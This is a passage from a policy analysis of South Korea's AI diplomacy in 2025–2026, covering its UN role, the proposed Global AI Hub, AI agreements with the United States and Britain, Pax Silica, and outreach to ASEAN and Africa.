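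Korea has a more prominent role in the next session, which will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Cha, the ambassador who wrote the letter about the Security Council debate, is co-chairing the preparations. A co-chair of UN talks can normally consult governments before the meeting, suggest themes and influence who speaks on them. Like Wonki Min at the OECD, Cha can look for compromises but cannot make anyone agree. Cha has to deal with all UN members, however, whereas Min was working with a few dozen mostly like-minded governments.

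Those governments are badly divided. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that the draft came from Russia and expressed support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Korea's vote is not known.

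The result probably exaggerates the opposition Cha will face. Spain helped negotiate the Dialogue's creation and Estonia co-chaired its first session, so the EU is unlikely to have turned against it. EU governments may have disliked the wording or the sponsor. American resistance is more fundamental, because Kratsios's statement in the Security Council left little room for any UN body that tries to govern AI.

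Access to AI, the subject Lee cares about most, may not be an easier one for Cha, because the large powers disagree about how to provide it. In the Security Council, China promised developing countries 200 training programmes, while Kratsios promoted exports of complete American AI systems. Korea has ties to both countries and exports AI hardware itself. Cha could perhaps get both governments to describe their programmes in the same session, which would help countries choosing between them. A common position on who should pay for access, or on what conditions suppliers may set, would be much harder to reach.

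### The Global AI Hub

Korea's most ambitious plan at the UN is the Global AI Hub, which grew out of its earlier project for an Asia-Pacific AI Center. UN agencies and development banks would share AI staff, tools and infrastructure in Korea. For example, an agency that helps migrants and one that delivers food might both need to forecast where people will flee, and could develop one model together.

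Prime Minister Kim Min-seok first convened a task force on 10 March 2026. It was to lead the creation of a platform for coordinating AI work across UN agencies and bring the platform's headquarters to Korea, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). A week later, Korea signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies in Geneva, according to Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies*. They were the ITU, the World Health Organization, the World Food Programme, and the agencies for labour, migration and development.

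By 21 May the number of organisations had risen to nine, and they joined Korea in declaring a common vision for the Hub at an event in Seoul. The ITU's notice, *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026), calls this a launch, although nothing had opened.

Korea also wants development banks to take part, because UN agencies rarely have the money to spread AI tools across whole countries. At the May event, finance minister Koo Yun-cheol proposed linking the Hub to a second one run by the banks. According to Digital Today's *South Korea declares global AI hub vision with nine international organisations*, the agencies would identify what developing countries need, then build and test models, and the banks would help pay for larger projects. One part of this already exists, a World Bank centre for AI and digital knowledge that opened in Songdo, a district of Incheon, in December 2025.

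Korean officials present the Hub as something they have already won. In The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids*, they describe beating richer bidders. The officials have an interest in the outcome, and even if their account is accurate, it shows only that the agencies preferred Korea's offer to the others, not that they have agreed to come.

The local news site Breeze in Busan made this objection in *South Korea’s UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), soon after the signing in Geneva. It wrote that Korea had "not yet secured a UN AI institution" and that the real test would be whether the country could put together a credible legal, financial and institutional offer. It did accept that the letter had turned hosting UN work from a mere ambition into a matter for government preparation.

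The objection is strong because a letter of intent commits an agency to very little. If the ITU wanted to move a team to Korea, someone would have to pay for the posts, and Korea would have to agree on the legal status of the office and its staff. The ITU's member states might also want a say. The other agencies have their own budgets and governing bodies, so Korea would need to repeat much of this with each of them or persuade them all to accept a single arrangement. The agencies would also have to decide who runs the shared platform and who may use its data, which could be awkward for those that hold health records or the details of refugees and migrants.

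In Korea, the contest to host the Hub has moved faster than these negotiations. Incheon's mayor, Park Chandae, gathered representatives of international organisations in Songdo on 23 July and asked for their help in attracting it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives*, he pointed out that 15 such organisations already work within walking distance of each other there. With the World Bank's centre in the same district, Incheon has a good practical case. Park also described the Hub as a UN-affiliated platform that would set global standards and ethical norms for AI. That role goes well beyond sharing staff and tools, and is close to the kind of international authority the United States has said it will reject.

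By early December 2026, Korea did not appear to have announced a host city for the Hub, an opening date or a legal agreement with any of the agencies. It also did not appear to have published a figure for the Hub in the 2027 budget. Korea can decide its own funding without anyone else's consent, so a budget line would be the first solid evidence that the Hub is more than a shared intention.

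## AI agreements with the United States, Britain and other partners

Korea has also signed AI agreements with individual governments, covering subjects that hardly appear in its APEC and UN proposals, such as exports, investment and the protection of sensitive technology. The most important are with the United States, and they make it harder for Korea to present itself as sharing AI with everyone.

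### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Korea took up Kratsios's offer of "dealmaking and diplomacy" five weeks after the Security Council debate. On 29 October 2025, during Trump's visit to Gyeongju, Bae and Kratsios signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, space and 6G mobile networks. Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) quotes the main passage on AI, in which the two governments say they intend to work together on:

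- AI policies that favour innovation;
- exports of "trusted AI technology stacks", which normally means chips, data centres, models and software that a customer can buy together;
- datasets that are ready for use in AI;
- stronger enforcement of the measures that protect technology;
- industry standards;
- children's "digital wellbeing".

They also agreed to cooperate on research security, which means keeping sensitive research from being stolen or shared without permission. The details that the White House has published about children are mostly about education. Korea joined an initiative by First Lady Melania Trump to promote technology and learning, according to the White House's *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future* (2025).

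The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it by written notice. It also provides no money (McKenzie, 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*). Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that results could take years because each new project might need a full review in both countries. The State Department had closed the office that oversaw such scientific agreements earlier that year.

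The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* shows American aims most clearly. It lists joint AI exports for both countries, but only the Korean list includes reducing "operational burdens for technology companies and digital application platforms" and removing barriers to new ways of hosting data. This suggests the Trump administration saw Korean regulation as a particular problem for American companies.

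Korea wanted help with its AI industry. Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025) reports that Ha Jungwoo, then Lee's senior secretary for AI, said joint research and exports would help Korea become one of the top three AI powers. The Korean government also hoped to ease worries about its place on an American list of "sensitive countries", which can mean extra checks on visiting scientists. Asia Business Daily interpreted the plan to build an AI ecosystem across Asia as partly aimed at China, whose premier, Li Qiang, had just urged Korea and Japan to cooperate more on technology.

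The safety part of the deal mainly concerns measurement. The White House says it will "refocus" the partnership between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Korea's AI Safety Institute on standards and metrology, the science of measurement. This work can make models safer because testers in two countries need comparable methods to trust each other's results. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also lists safety standards among the plans. But the official summaries don't mention joint testing for dangerous capabilities or a system for reporting accidents, and "refocus" implies that the institutes would drop or reduce some of their earlier work.

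A trade agreement the next month put more pressure on Korea than the memorandum did. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the two governments commit to ensuring that laws on digital services do not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them, and to making it easier to move data across borders. The agreement also includes 350 billion dollars of Korean investment and an American tariff of 15 per cent on Korean cars and many other goods, so Korea has more to lose if Washington decides that it has broken these commitments. The fact sheet does not mention AI regulation, but a dispute over online platforms or data could easily involve AI services.

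Lee and Trump also reaffirmed in the fact sheet that they would keep working together on military AI, even though the United States voted against Korea's UN resolution that month.

South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out the technology deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). The group does not appear to have published any results. In March, the American start-up Reflection AI and a Korean retail conglomerate announced plans for a data centre with Nvidia servers, reportedly the largest in Korea. The Trump administration called the project a win for its AI export programme, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026). Korea is buying American technology in this case, although the memorandum also envisages the two countries exporting together.

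### Pax Silica and Lee's San Francisco declaration

On 12 December 2025, Korea became a founding member of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The other founders were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and the United States, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the founding declaration as non-binding. No public account of the signing mentions a payment or special condition for Korea.

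The group grew quickly. By August 2026, 25 countries had signed the declaration and 35 had signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI, according to ITIF (2026). Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that Korea's second vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, presented the country's chip strategy at a Pax Silica summit in Washington that June and urged closer cooperation on supply chains.

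The next month Lee travelled to San Francisco and set out his own plan to an audience of business leaders. The text of his speech, Lee's *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains four promises:

- **Supply.** Korea will be an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain and a reliable source of chips. Lee cited an investment plan of about 4,700 trillion won, announced in June.
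- **Use.** Korea will put AI to work faster than any other country. A project called "AI for All", covering all 50 million citizens, was to start towards the end of 2026.
- **Expansion.** Korea will help more countries take part in AI, through the Global AI Hub and through tools that suit each country's language, culture and industries.
- **Responsibility.** Korea will develop AI around human needs, share its experience with the AI Basic Act and promote the AI basic society abroad.

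Although Lee called it a declaration, no other government signed it. He gave figures or dates for the first two promises, but not for the two that concern other countries. He also made a business case for access to AI, saying that support for developing countries should go beyond narrowing the AI divide and be an "investment in the shared prosperity of a global AI ecosystem" that creates new services and markets. That argument suits an audience of executives, but countries too poor to become customers soon have less to gain from it. Lee mentioned safety only when he spoke of the AI Basic Act.

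Korea signed a different San Francisco declaration, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026. Kim Jina, back in the city for a Pax Silica retreat, signed for Korea. The other signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They promised to protect sensitive technology, including software, components and manufacturing knowledge, especially where it could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. They also promised to protect infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026).

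This goes further for Korea than the Technology Prosperity Deal, because the ten governments plan to coordinate their responses to economic coercion and rely less on vulnerable suppliers. Five working groups will handle innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the signatories had left open how they would carry out these plans. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put 250 million dollars into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that, if any, the department had spent. The declaration does not name China, although its language on coercion and unauthorised technology transfers fits American complaints about Chinese practices.

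### Korea's AI law in talks with Washington

The day after the signing, Kim met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica. She explained the aims of the AI Basic Act and described Korea's plans for semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Helberg asked where Korean AI policy was heading and proposed more cooperation between companies, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026). Kim also asked the US government to support Korean investment projects in the United States and make sure Korean businesspeople could travel there reliably.

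The article relies on the Korean foreign ministry's account and records no American objection to the law. Kim explained the law, which suggests that the ministry expected questions about it. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration is also fairly mild in *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, where it tells American companies that the law brings both opportunities and new compliance requirements.

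In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF objected to the use of computing power as a sign of risk in South Korea's AI law, arguing that it does not reliably predict how dangerous a model is. ITIF also wanted Korea to replace paperwork for high-impact systems with requirements based on results. But it proposed that Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems already in use and publish its findings, which would give the institute a larger role in safety than the official summaries of the Technology Prosperity Deal describe.

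Korea has responded by explaining and promoting the law. In San Francisco, Lee presented it to other countries as experience in putting safe and trustworthy AI into practice, but did not offer to change it.

### Britain and AI safety

Korea made its most specific commitments on AI safety in its work with Britain in 2023 and 2024. Three weeks after Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, signed the Downing Street Accord in London. The Accord is a broad political statement on defence, trade and technology, and the two governments agreed a digital partnership alongside it.

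Companies including South Korea's Samsung and Naver made the safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in 2024. They promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Governments including Britain, South Korea and the United States signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety.

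The official summaries of the American deal contain nothing as specific about severe risks. This difference has more to do with timing than with the choice of partner, because the United States also supported the Seoul texts under President Joe Biden. Britain's emphasis has also changed since then, and in February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The British and Korean institutes do not appear to have published an agreement with each other, and it is unclear how much the two governments have done under the digital partnership.

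South Korea and Britain's most recent AI agreement concerns standards. On 11 June 2026, Korea's standards agency signed a memorandum on "pre-standardization" with its counterparts in Britain, Australia, Canada and Singapore, according to Hong's *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations* (2026). The United States did not take part. Pre-standardization usually means agreeing on terms, evidence and test methods before drafting a formal standard. The work is modest, but countries that do it together can take a common position to international standards bodies.

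### ASEAN and Africa

Lee has made his case for sharing AI mostly to groups of countries and development banks. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he spoke in a session on sustaining development cooperation as global aid shrinks. The presidents of the World Bank and the African Development Bank attended the session, according to *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*.

Three months later, on 9 September, Korea signed a letter of intent with one of those banks, the African Development Bank, for a Korea-Africa AI hub. Finance minister Koo Yun-cheol and the bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, signed it in Seoul. The hub would probably be in Korea and would bring governments, banks, universities and companies together on projects in Africa. Korean public and private institutions would fund it, and the two sides would review progress over the next two years, according to the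 bank's press release, *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (allAfrica, 2026).

The letter of intent has the same weakness as the one for the Global AI Hub, since the press release gives no budget or opening date. But Korea and the bank already have a joint trust fund that can pay for such work, and Korea has contributed about 133 million dollars to it since 2006. The bank says that about 50 million dollars of this went to technical help and project preparation, which helped finance more than 40 operations worth over 6 billion dollars. Many of those projects might have gone ahead without Korean money. Still, the fund gives the Africa hub a better start than a new institution would have.

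Lee's offer to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is newer and vaguer. At a summit in Manila on 16 November 2026, he proposed an AI partnership and pledged that Korea would lead in making sure everyone benefits from AI, according to Theresia's *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (2026). Korea does not appear to have published a budget or work plan for the partnership.

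### A trusted supplier that also shares

Kim signed the Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco, promising the other signatories that Korea would guard sensitive technology. One day later, Lee made the ASEAN proposal, which promised Southeast Asian countries to spread the benefits of AI.

The two promises can fit together because they mostly concern different things. The Pax Silica declaration covers technology that could help a hostile military. An African health ministry that wants to train its staff, or a Southeast Asian government that wants an AI system in its own language, needs little of that technology. Close ties with Washington may even give Korea more to share, since its data centres depend on American processors. Pax Silica has also become less exclusive. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, called it an American "inner circle" soon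 after the launch, but India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have since joined.

The strain would appear when a country wants advanced hardware and also works closely with China. Suppose an ASEAN government asked Korea to help build a large data centre, and Chinese companies already ran part of its network. Korea could train the engineers without upsetting anyone. If it supplied the hardware, its Pax Silica partners might worry that Chinese companies would get to use it. The declaration alone would probably not stop the sale, but American export rules could if the processors were American. The United States tightened those rules on the day Lee spoke in Manila. The ASEAN government's access to AI would then depend partly on conditions set by the United States.

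Chinese state media already make a broader version of this criticism. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. China has an obvious interest in that argument, and it restricts exports of its own rare earths. Opposition in the Philippines is harder to dismiss, because joining the supply chain can leave a poorer country with many of the burdens. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations there oppose a Pax Silica industrial hub that they say would strain water and power supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous people.

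Korea also has its own reasons not to depend entirely on the United States. *How AI Cooperation Can Save the U.S.-ROK Trade Talks*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warned that heavy use of tariffs could push Lee's government to seek closer ties with other countries, including China and Russia. It recommended a wider U.S.-Korean partnership on trade, science and technology instead. The Technology Prosperity Deal partly achieved this, but the tariffs remained.

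Korea does not appear to have answered the charge of exclusivity directly. Lee came closest in his San Francisco speech, where he called for a global AI market "in which all nations can participate" and said cooperation must not stop at technologically advanced countries. He did not say what Korea would do if the United States objected to one of Korea's partners. The training and language tools Korea offers are unlikely to force it to choose between the two, but its chip exports could.
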